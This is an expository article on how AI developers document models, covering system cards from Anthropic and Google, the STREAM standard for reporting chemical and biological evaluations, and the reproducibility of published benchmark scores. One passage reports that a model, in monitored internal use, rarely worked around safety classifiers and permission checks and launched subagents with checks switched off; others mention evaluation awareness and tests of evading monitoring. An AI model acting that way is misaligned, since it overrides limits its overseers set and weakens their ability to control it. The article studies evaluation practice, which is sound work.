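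One program searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models grade it by majority vote. Grading 50 models cost less than $3. The program has been tried on many kinds of model, but comparing its grades with human graders' would be a better test of whether they are right. The program grades how fully a developer has documented a model, so a developer can earn full marks for reporting a high failure rate.

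A common template would reduce the confusion, but templates go out of date. A NIST consortium is preparing a draft standard, and Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest updating it by regularly comparing its words and headings with those in Hugging Face cards. In their first comparison, the words that were frequent in the cards but not in the draft included "mixed" and "precision", which describe a training setting, and "optional", which looks like more leftover template text. The draft puts more weight on words such as "performance" and "analyses". A standard that followed the cards too closely would copy their neglect of evaluation. Bajcsy and Keyrouz want people to review every change to the standard.

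Language models could also write the cards. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this from 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. They used several language models to produce a reference card from all three sources. Two human raters gave a sample of these reference cards an average of about 4.1 out of 5. The models being tested had to write a card from the paper alone.

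The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 out of 5 for the quality of the model cards it generated but left out 21% of the fields that the references had filled in. It may have had an advantage, since it had also picked out the source passages for the references, and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges. Giving it all three sources hardly improved its scores. Across all the models, ethical considerations were among the fields most often missing. The tests mostly used small or inexpensive models from 2025, so the best current ones would probably omit less, but Zhang and colleagues advise treating any generated card as a draft for a person to check.

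A language model can summarise a developer's tests, but if the developer never measured a failure rate, someone has to run the documented model to measure it. With open weights, a deployer can do this on its own requests before committing to the model.

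## System cards from the largest developers

Nobody can download the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so most outsiders cannot run their own tests until the company opens access. Before release, they learn about a model's behaviour mainly from its system card.

One of the longest system cards is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It has about 210 pages, compared with 319 in the June card for the previous version. Fable and Mythos are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic moved both to version 5.2 on 9 November. The new card keeps the same main sections. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes very long analyses of system cards,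 reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What Anthropic's card contains

Some of the tests evaluate the model as a chatbot, and others as an agent that acts through tools over many steps, for example by editing files or browsing the web. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

| Section | Pages | What Anthropic tested |
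|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, danger from the model's own misaligned behaviour |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, strength of the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful and harmless requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of agents, prompt injection |
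| Alignment | 49 | Misleading users, breaking rules, honesty, ability to evade monitoring |
| Model welfare | 27 | How the model describes its circumstances and preferences |
| Capabilities | 40 | More than 30 benchmarks in coding, mathematics, office work, health care and other fields |

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and readers have to check which version of the model each one used. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what ordinary customers get, so a result for Mythos may overstate how much help a criminal could get from Fable. For a few tests it used a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

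### What the numbers measure

The card's closest measure to a simple misbehaviour rate is the share of harmful requests that the model handles badly. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, where the system prompt (instructions that precede each conversation) includes safety instructions. A business that uses the model through the programming interface writes its own system prompt, so it may not get the better result.

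Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when both had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower, though within the error bars. Models with the same net score can differ in ways that matter to users. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20, scores 40. A model that gets 70 right and 30 wrong also scores 40, but it gives users 50% more wrong answers.

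Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is its automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated scenarios and scores its conduct. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit of Claude Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios. If some behaviour never appeared in 2,000 independent scenarios, the rule of three would put its rate below 0.15%. That bound would apply only to Anthropic's scenarios, which may be very different from customers' conversations. Anthropic uses the audit mainly to compare models. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The card also has a section on the audit's potential blind spots.

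Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Very rarely, the model started subagents (helpers that take on part of a job) with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

This is the only misbehaviour rate in the card's executive summary, which doesn't give the number of completions. A rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases in every million. The reported rate covers only what the monitoring caught, so if the monitoring missed half the cases, the true rate would be twice as high. An AI company's staff also probably use the model differently from staff at a hospital or a law firm.

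The smallest samples are in tests with people. Mowshowitz quotes one from the 5.2 card, in which experts worked on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same. Anthropic gives the counts, so readers can calculate 95% confidence intervals of 54% to 96% and 62% to 98%. Even these are probably too narrow, because the participants worked in teams and their answers may not be independent. A comparison group working without the model would provide better evidence than the participants' own opinions.

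Anthropic mentions uncertainty for some other results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, reports that the model's election-integrity scores were slightly lower than its predecessor's but within the margin of error. Many other comparisons in the two executive summaries use only words, such as "somewhat more often" or "broadly comparable", so a reader can't use them to estimate how often a behavior would occur across the number of requests a business expects.

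### How the results lead to a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the company uses its test results to judge whether a model has crossed them. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, which requires the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The company used these results to decide which safeguards were needed, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

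Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher feasibility score would have crossed the threshold, and whether a 5 out of 10 would have been enough. In the exercise with experts, no team's report had ever scored more than 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, usually correctly.

For one test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did have a range of scores linked to a threshold. The test measured how well the helpful-only version could run a covert influence campaign, and the model scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the score. But if a high score proves nothing, the test could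 never have shown that a model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic needs a harder test.

The Opus 5.5 card contains a clearer measure. Anthropic looked for a lasting doubling in the speed of its development work that it could credit to AI, and found none. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group METR had estimated by November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. METR may not have measured exactly the same thing as Anthropic, but its estimate leaves open whether the speedup was more or less than double. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

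Anthropic also cites outside testing of Opus 5.5 as consistent with its own finding. METR (2026) ran the tests over ten business days using five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR says it did not set out to check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The card's summary gives no probability for either rating, so it is hard to tell how much the risk changed.

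### Google's shorter card and longer report

Google splits the same kind of material between model cards and a separate report, which contains its tests for catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews". The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that they are meant to provide essential information about a model, including known limitations, ways of reducing risk and safety performance.

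Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model, is dated 13 October 2026. The companion *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. For each of the three kinds of misuse, Google describes the threat, assesses whether the model has reached a critical capability level, and includes a section on independent external testing. The report also has sections on elicitation, which anyone trying to repeat the tests would need.

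The two companies reach similar conclusions about automated research. Google reports in one heading "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and in another that parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. But ruling out a significant acceleration is a stronger claim than ruling out a lasting doubling, since a company whose research had sped up by half could reasonably rule out only the doubling.

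In the frontier safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its harm estimates "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical and empirical data. It uses them to decide which scenarios to study first. A ranking can be correct even when the estimates behind it are too inaccurate for a forecast. If one scenario is a hundred times as harmful as another, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten will still put them in the right order.

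A buyer with an hour will find Google's short card easier to use than 210 pages from Anthropic, but has to know about the second document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more information than Google's earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses.

### Cards that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) 22 days later, on 16 April, and promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the first release. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in April that Google had not published a card because it considered the release experimental. But Google had opened the model to free users of the Gemini app within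 a week, so many people were using it before any safety results were published.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. This makes some sense for tests of catastrophic risk, which matter most for the strongest models, but less for everyday failures. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 only through its API, for companies building their own products, and those companies need to know how often a model fails even if it is not the most capable one.

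Since then, developers have more often released leading models together with their cards. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card on launch day, 22 September 2026, and linked to it in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon has the same date as the model's general release, which *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained Google's approach to safety on the same day.

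The card still came 13 days after the model was first announced. Kavukcuoglu presented Argon on 30 September, and *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported highly competitive benchmark scores the same day, so the public saw the favourable numbers before the card. This delay did less harm than the one in 2025, because only a small group of testers focused on cyber defence could use Argon in the meantime.

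Google's model card index shows only the date of the latest update for most models, so it is little help in checking whether a card was published late. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, which is neither when the model was released nor when its first card was published. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no entry, and Google says in a footnote that it released the model as experimental.

### Comparing one developer's card with another's

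Someone choosing between two models needs to compare their cards. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) tries to make this easier by condensing 22 model and system cards into something like Pokémon cards. The system cards in the collection average about 30,700 words, roughly two hours of reading, and Anthropic's are the longest on average. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for one or two pages. The collection has since grown to 28 models, and its website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words.

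System cards do not all report the same tests, which makes their length matter more. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to deploy it. Some report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. The researchers acknowledge that developers often have good reasons for inventing new tests, because the old ones may miss the risks they care about. But two developers can each publish many pages of results with very few in common.

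Even when two cards share a benchmark, the settings may differ, as they did for Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU. Developers may choose different subsets of the tasks, let the model reason for longer, or use different scaffolding, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its steps. For example, a model with a 70% chance of solving each task scores about 70% with one attempt per task. If the scaffolding can recognise a failure and allows a second, independent attempt, the score rises to about 91%, because the chance that both attempts fail is only 9% (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). In its Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, so numbers side by side in a table may come from tests with different settings.

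Many familiar benchmarks are also nearly saturated. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, scores of 97% and 98% differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance. Harder benchmarks solve this problem, but their scores can't be compared with earlier models' scores on the old ones. Campsie and colleagues also discuss evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic has reported this in its own models and warns that it lowers confidence in how well a test reflects real behaviour.

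Campsie and colleagues identify Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, though xAI had published shorter cards before. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding a fixed reminder of the company's safety policy to each API request, and filtering user input.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

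*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares developers by scoring them on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

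A company's score could fall between the two editions without any change in what it published, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators, adding new ones on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and made the standard stricter. For example, if a company had met 60 of the old indicators, and the researchers replaced 20 of those with harder ones of which it met only five, its score would drop to 45. The researchers also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, whose 14 pulled the average down. Some companies probably did become more secretive, but the two averages alone can't show how much of the fall from 58 to 40 this explains.

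The lack of usage information is the most serious gap for anyone trying to predict failures, because outsiders can't calculate an overall failure rate from a card's results without knowing each use's share of traffic.

A very long card can also omit basic facts about the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, although their card was 319 pages long. The 5.1 card has about a page on training, where Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This is far less detail than Gebru and colleagues proposed for a datasheet.

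### Reasons for withholding detail

OpenAI withheld the size, training data and training methods of GPT-4 from its 2023 technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Both reasons have some merit, but they apply to different parts of a card.

Developers have an understandable reason to keep their training methods and data mixtures secret, because competitors could copy them. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the Index, although IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose. Competition is a weaker reason to omit sample sizes or confidence intervals, which would not help a rival train a model. A developer may worry that publishing an honest failure rate will send customers to a competitor that publishes none, but that worry would shrink if all developers reported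 the same tests.

The security argument for withholding details is strongest when they would help someone cause harm, such as the steps a model got right in planning a biological weapon or the exact wording of a successful jailbreak. A failure rate for a broad category helps an attacker much less. Anthropic has published some unflattering comparisons at this broad level. Its card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison, and handled long conversations about tracking and surveillance worse than Opus 5. Anthropic evidently decided that customers' need to know about these weaknesses outweighed the value of the information to attackers.

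Developers also keep test questions private so that the answers don't end up in training data, where a later model could memorise them. An agent that can search the web might also look up the answers to public questions. The Fable 5.1 card therefore has an appendix with the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of difficult academic questions that Anthropic used to test the model's search skills. Private questions make a score more trustworthy in these respects, but prevent outsiders from repeating the test. A developer could give the questions to an independent tester under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish how many questions there were, who or what graded the answers, and how uncertain the result is without revealing any of the questions.

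## Three reports of chemical and biological tests, checked against a reporting standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in detail what a developer should report about its tests, including private ones. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and "model report" is their term for a system card.

Eight researchers published the standard in August 2025. Most worked at GovAI (an AI governance research organisation), METR, Stanford or SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation that writes some of the tests developers use). They built on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight, and revised the standard after comments from 23 outside experts, some at AI companies. This first version covers only benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though many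 of its items would also suit other tests.

### What a developer has to report

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test is about, the scores that would be evidence for or against it, a sample question and answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, how well graders agreed |
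| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or highest scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group was, how it scored and under what conditions, or why there was none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, any disagreements |

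A score means little to readers who don't know which scores would be worrying, so developers should say which would suggest that a model has a dangerous ability and which would suggest that it lacks one. A test may give stronger evidence for one of these conclusions than for the other. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a fairly easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score would only justify further testing.

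The reasons for the other items are mostly practical. A model that grades written answers may favour answers from its own model family, so the developer should compare some of its grades with those of human experts. A model that refuses a question scores as badly as one that doesn't know the answer, so readers need to know which safeguards were active. The highest score matters as well as the average because a single dangerous answer could do harm. Human baselines also need care, because experts given too little time or pay will do badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

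The interpretation group covers how the developer reached its judgement, including how long the safety team had to study the results before release. It also includes a forecast of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. The standard does not require the developer to check the forecast later.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a longer list of details that earns a full point. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of times the testers ran the benchmark. Information counts only if it is in the system card itself, so a developer gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

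McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a report that falls short on any criterion. But the points measure only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by thoroughly describing a bad test.

### The reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard that October to OpenAI's system card for o3 (published 16 April 2025), Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro (the version published 27 June). All three cards came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. They were among the most detailed cards available. Some other companies had published too little about their chemical and biological tests to make a comparison worthwhile.

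For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one did the first round of grading for Gemini. The researchers sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

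The standard has 28 criteria, but Reed and colleagues summarise their results out of 23 without explaining the difference. The likely reason is that some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only if people grade the answers and another three only if a model does. Three apply only if there is a human baseline and two only if there isn't. At most 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria can therefore apply to one test. By the same count, 22 apply to a written test with no human baseline, and 19 apply to a multiple-choice test with no baseline, because it needs no grader. The paper includes both of these totals, although the count doesn't fit every test.

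OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. If we count only the best grade that any of the three reports earned on each criterion, they fully met eight criteria, partly met eight and missed seven.

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill, because one developer had often reported what another left out. All three used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problem-solving in laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores for it, which Google DeepMind did not, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals.

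### A missing baseline and an easier format

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model had improved, but not whether it was as good as an expert. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and, given the margin of error, may have matched them on the other three.

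One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, as the researchers note beside their chart. On the virology test, Gemini had to pick the one correct answer from a list, while the experts took the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which they had to identify all the correct answers without knowing how many there were.

The same choice of format affected the o3 report. OpenAI used the single-answer version, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. Someone reading the card would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

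To answer a single-answer question correctly, a model only has to rate the right option as more plausible than the others, so learning exactly why each of the others is wrong may not raise its score. If it has to select all the correct answers, a mistake about any option makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose each question has five options, and a model independently judges each one correctly 81% of the time. It will answer about 35% of questions correctly, because 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time will answer about 44% correctly, so a difference of four percentage points per option produces a difference of about nine points in the score.

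Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version was saturated. Without a confidence interval, readers also can't rule out that the two scores matched by chance. OpenAI disclosed the format in the card, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after o3 came out. OpenAI also clearly explained how it had changed another benchmark from multiple choice to written answers. A similar note on the virology test could have warned readers that the format might be too easy to show a difference between the two models.

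### A private test with 33 questions

The Opus 4 card reports results from a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons, which it describes only briefly. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the questions require recalling facts or making plans, which a sample question would have helped to show.

It would not have made the test longer, though. Suppose a model scored 60% on 33 independent questions. By the usual standard error formula, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on questions of this kind would extend about 17 points either way, from 43% to 77%. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 370 questions.

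Running the same 33 questions many times doesn't solve this, and STREAM is too lenient here because it lets developers choose their own measure of uncertainty. The standard's example answer reports an average of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of about five points either way. That interval appears to reflect only the variation between runs, since their standard deviation is 8.2 points and 1.96 × 8.2/√10 ≈ 5.1. An interval that also covered other questions on the same subject would usually be wider.

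### Results that would have changed the conclusion

Reed and colleagues discuss three of the seven criteria that none of the reports met even partly: a sample question, a sufficiently detailed account of elicitation, and falsification conditions. Falsification conditions are the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion, especially a higher estimate of the risk. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered these conditions beforehand, publicly or with a credible outside body.

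In STREAM's example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will move a model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. The developer comes close to stating what result would have stopped the release, but may not go quite that far, since it could add safeguards at the higher risk level and still release the model on schedule.

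OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but neither company explained in its report what combination of results would have changed its overall conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but want them to publish an indicative set of worrying results beforehand, which developers could revise as they learn more.

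That is a modest request, and it would make later explanations easier to judge. In 2026, Anthropic had plausible reasons for treating Mythos 5.1's score on the influence-campaign test as inconclusive. If it had stated before the test what would make a score inconclusive, readers would know that it had not looked for those reasons after seeing the result.

### Reporting in 2026

Nobody appears to have published STREAM grades for a 2026 system card, so progress can't be measured directly. The chemical and biological section of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes many of the details in the STREAM template, though the card doesn't follow the template. Anthropic states what score it would consider notable on each of three automated tests for the lower threshold, CB-1. On the virology test, that score is the experts' average, 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic also gives 95% confidence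 intervals for two of the tests and explains that, where refusals would have lowered the scores, testers used an earlier version of the model without safeguards.

Anthropic had updated its software for the virology test and reported results from both versions. With the new software, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. With the old software, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 5 scored 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and readers can see why, because the ranking of the two models depends on the software. This reporting is much better than the treatment of the same test in 2025.

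However, Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of the three tests, and those descriptions would earn no credit under STREAM's single-document rule. Anthropic's conclusion about the higher threshold, CB-2, also depends heavily on a few experts' opinions. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third scored it 0.

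Fuller reporting lets outsiders find problems like these. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, three of them for chemistry. They also questioned a comparison with human specialists on a biological design task. Because the card reported the time and token limits, they could estimate that the specialists had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so its score may understate its ability.

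Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also gives more detail about test conditions. It combines results from repeated runs and includes versions of some tests that let the model use tools. Meta found that scores varied somewhat with the system prompt, and warned that good tools can hide differences between models, much as the easier virology format did.

Government guidance now covers some of the same topics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends human baselines where useful, enough questions for adequate statistical power, and checks of automated graders against human judgement. But it does not cover the interpretation of results, where falsification conditions belong. Developers' policies don't reliably fill this gap, since the safety frameworks of five leading companies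 sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

### Hazards and leaked questions

Developers may object that reporting all this could help an attacker or leak test questions into later models' training data.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lets developers black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also recommends publishing one example with hazardous details removed. If a developer can't safely publish other information, STREAM lets it show that information to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print the body's statement in the card. This earns the same credit as publishing the details.

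Publishing one question out of 33 does little to compromise the test. If a later model memorised that question, its score would rise by at most three points, and the developer could stop counting the question. Publishing a whole test is much riskier. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the international network, recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions and sharing sensitive details only with trusted organisations or the developer.

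The concern about hazards doesn't apply to most of the list, including most falsification conditions, which can be plain scores.

Elicitation details are harder to publish because the prompts and tools that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities would also help an attacker. If the details are withheld, outsiders have to trust whoever checked them, and that person needs enough time and access to check them properly. For Mythos 5.1, the outside reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked for an independent check of its unpublished chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess some other risks.

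## A hundred thousand published benchmark scores, and whether they can be repeated

Published scores on mathematics tests rarely come with the settings used to produce them. A developer can have good reasons to withhold prompts that bring out a model's knowledge of pathogens, but the settings for a mathematics test are no use to an attacker. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked what information came with each result.

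### Joining the records

The results were scattered across leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs, in incompatible formats. Reuel and colleagues combined test results with descriptions of the benchmarks and facts about the models. The test results come from Every Eval Ever, a common format and public repository for results submitted by researchers, produced by popular testing software or copied from leaderboards. The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a program that uses a language model to draft a description from a benchmark's paper and web pages, then checks the draft for factual errors. The facts about the models, such as size and release date, come from two public catalogues.

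To join these records, the project's software has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It also has to split records that contain several results. One record for GPT-4o held scores on five benchmarks and their average. The software stored the five scores separately, so that the score for MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) appears beside other organisations' scores on that benchmark. It marked the average as a summary.

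Each score then gets a path with five levels. The paper's example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

- Family (a group of related benchmarks): MATH
- Composite (a suite that combines several benchmarks): Artificial Analysis
- Benchmark: MATH-500
- Split (a part of the benchmark): advanced maths
- Metric: accuracy

The path shows that the claim is about one part of a particular version of MATH, as reported by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It doesn't include the test settings. Three organisations have published MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 98.9% also comes from Artificial Analysis, so even a full path can lead to more than one number.

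### What was missing

The software computes four signals for readers, who can see them either in plain language or with the technical details.

| Signal | What it checks | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the score comes with the basic settings for a rerun | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (96.5%) lack at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark and its results has been filled in | The median for the 635 benchmarks is 10.7% |
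| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone independent reported the score | 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs have results from one party only |
| Comparability | Whether scores that should match differ by more than 5% | 94 of 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric (51.9%) |

For most tests, the reproducibility check requires only two settings, the temperature and the maximum response length. The temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the maximum length matters because a proof cut off halfway gets no credit. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of the combinations and the maximum length for 95.6%. Tests of agents also need a description of the agent's plan and its limits, and none of them had these.

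The other 1,763 combinations pass the check, but some are probably not repeatable either, because a result can pass without the exact prompt. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compares its own test results with those of HELM, a large benchmark study, on 14 shared benchmarks. On ten of these, the models ranked in a similar order in both studies (an average correlation of 0.74). On the other four, where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched the key, the correlation was only 0.25. Only HELM's prompts included worked examples, which probably affected how the models formatted their answers. These correlations are very rough because only three models appear in both studies.

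Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an independent tester. On average, the independent results included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' results included 0.0%. The zero is a little suspicious, because developers sometimes put their settings in a footnote or an appendix, and software that copies scores from a table would miss them. Reuel and colleagues maintain that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. Someone could check this by searching the developers' original documents for the settings in those 180 cases.

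The completeness figure reflects the project's coverage more than the benchmarks themselves. A score of 10.7% means three fields out of 28 are filled in. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, and the rest have little besides their scores. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the 64 with a description are 93% complete on average, and the others 11%. Many of the benchmarks without a description may have thorough papers that the program has not yet processed.

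### How often organisations disagree

The 51.9% comes from a very small part of the data. About 900 model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and the software found a gap above 5% in 7.2% of them. In many of the other pairs, the scores agreed, or the parties had probably used different metrics and their scores could not be compared. The 181 groups are those that could be compared directly. For nearly all published scores, nobody knows whether a second organisation would get the same result.

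Some of the disagreements may arise only because the organisations tested different models. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the testing organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 comes in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the paper's example doesn't specify one. Two organisations that tested different sizes would get very different scores.

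Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that their software identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. When the software merges two different benchmarks, it creates a false disagreement. It can also split one benchmark in two, which hides that two organisations tested the same thing, so the 98.2% may be slightly too high.

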